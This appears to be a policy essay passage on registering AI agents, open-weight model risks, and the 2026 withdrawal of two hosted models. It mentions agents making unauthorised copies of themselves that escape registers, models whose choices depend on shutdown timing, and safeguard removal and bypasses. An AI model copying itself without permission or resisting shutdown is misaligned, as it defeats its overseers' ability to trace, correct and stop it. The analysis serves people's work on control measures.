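| Self-destruct period | When its permissions lapse |

An agent's record should also name someone accountable for it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes Werbach's proposal for a tiered register modelled on company law, in which basic registration gives each agent a unique identifier. The paper's own scheme would tie the agent to an identified legal person and to the documents that define its authority. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends identifiers together with time-limited credentials that the agent cannot pass on. Other parties could then check whom they were dealing with, trace an action afterwards and step in when an agent malfunctioned.

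Each agent needs its own identifier. A fingerprint computed from the weights is the same for every agent started from the same release, as *Who is the 'I' in AI?* points out, so it identifies the release but not the copy that did the damage. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore calls for identifiers that distinguish otherwise identical agents.

Existing registers do only part of this. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) compares five approaches, including Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, a directory for businesses. Such systems help people and programs find agents and check their identity, which is a different task from counting every copy. The European Union's AI register records that a system exists and who provides it. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, the register does not restrict what the system does while running,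 and it leaves out agents outside the law's list of high-risk uses, which are probably the majority.

A good register would help most with agents that people have forgotten. It could show which ones belonged to an employee who had left, or whom to call when one started deleting records. It would miss a copy that an agent made without permission, because nobody would have registered it. If the copy used the original's identifier, the register would show one agent where there were two. This is one reason to keep credentials in a form that the agent cannot pass on.

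Unlike a buried mine, an agent usually has to contact other systems to achieve anything, and those systems could reject any agent without a valid entry. As with identity binding, this works only if the other system checks, and a cheap television box is unlikely to.

### Models that anyone can download

Hiding a model's weights, encrypting them and limiting outgoing data are pointless when anyone may download the weights. The developer of an open-weight model can still train limits into it, but users can train them out. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have altered thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. They conclude that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removing them laborious.

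The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards. This is less reassuring for models than for mines, because one skilled person can share an altered model with everyone else, whereas disabling a mine's timer produces only one long-lived mine.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data may limit a model for longer, because somebody would have to teach it the missing knowledge rather than just unlock it. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which this significantly reduced what models knew about biological risks, though one attempt with OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective. It is unclear whether this could work for hacking, the skill an agent would most need in order to spread, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

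Developers also cannot recall a model once users have downloaded it. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it hosts itself. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous one. OpenAI could not do this for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. A developer can publish a corrected version of such a model, but each user decides whether to install it.

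There is still a substantial case for openness, which Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) detail in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Outsiders can examine an open-weight model instead of relying on its developer's claims. Organisations can run it on their own premises when their data must stay there, and adapt it to languages that large companies neglect. Defenders can use it to look for flaws in their own systems without depending on a few providers. Openness also spreads control over AI beyond a handful of companies and countries.

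Access to model weights helps researchers study how to limit agents. Because the weights were available, Cullen and colleagues could train Qwen and Llama models so that their choices depended less on when they would be shut down. Researchers outside the large companies could do little of this work on hosted models alone.

Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because, they say, no substantial evidence shows that open release makes it worse. Z.AI, which helped develop their framework, releases open-weight models itself, including the one that directed the copying in Anthropic's experiment. The incidents Anthropic disclosed in 2026 are consistent with their statement, since they involved models Anthropic had not released. But nobody has yet seen a full escape by either kind of model, so it is not possible to tell from the public record which kind makes one more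 likely.

Developers cannot recall a model's weights once they have released them openly, so it makes sense to wait when the risks are unclear. Casper and colleagues suggest staged release, in which a developer first offers partial access and watches for unexpected uses while it can still change its plans. Tse and colleagues want evaluations before an open release to use a lower danger threshold than those for a hosted model. After release, the main remaining limit is computing power, since the largest open-weight models still need expensive processors.

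### Two hosted models withdrawn and restored

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company received a US government order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June to suspend access by all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the next day that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the order. By then, Anthropic had switched off both models for every customer because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

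The controls were a response to a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that many weaker models could find the same flaws. The company also argued that one narrow bypass did not justify recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5 at first returned only for a set of American organisations.

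Fable 5 returned with a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. Because Anthropic hosts the model, the filter applied to all its users at once. If Fable 5 had been open-weight, the order might have ended official downloads after three days, but anyone who already had the weights could have kept using them, with or without the filter.

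The withdrawal also supports part of the case for openness. Customers lost Fable 5 for 19 days because of a decision they had no part in. Anyone running an open-weight model on their own machines would have been unaffected. If Anthropic is right about what other models could do, the order also left most of the ability that worried the government available in those models.

Hosting a model does not guarantee that every copy can be recalled. If somebody had stolen the weights before 12 June, the order would have switched off every copy except the stolen one.
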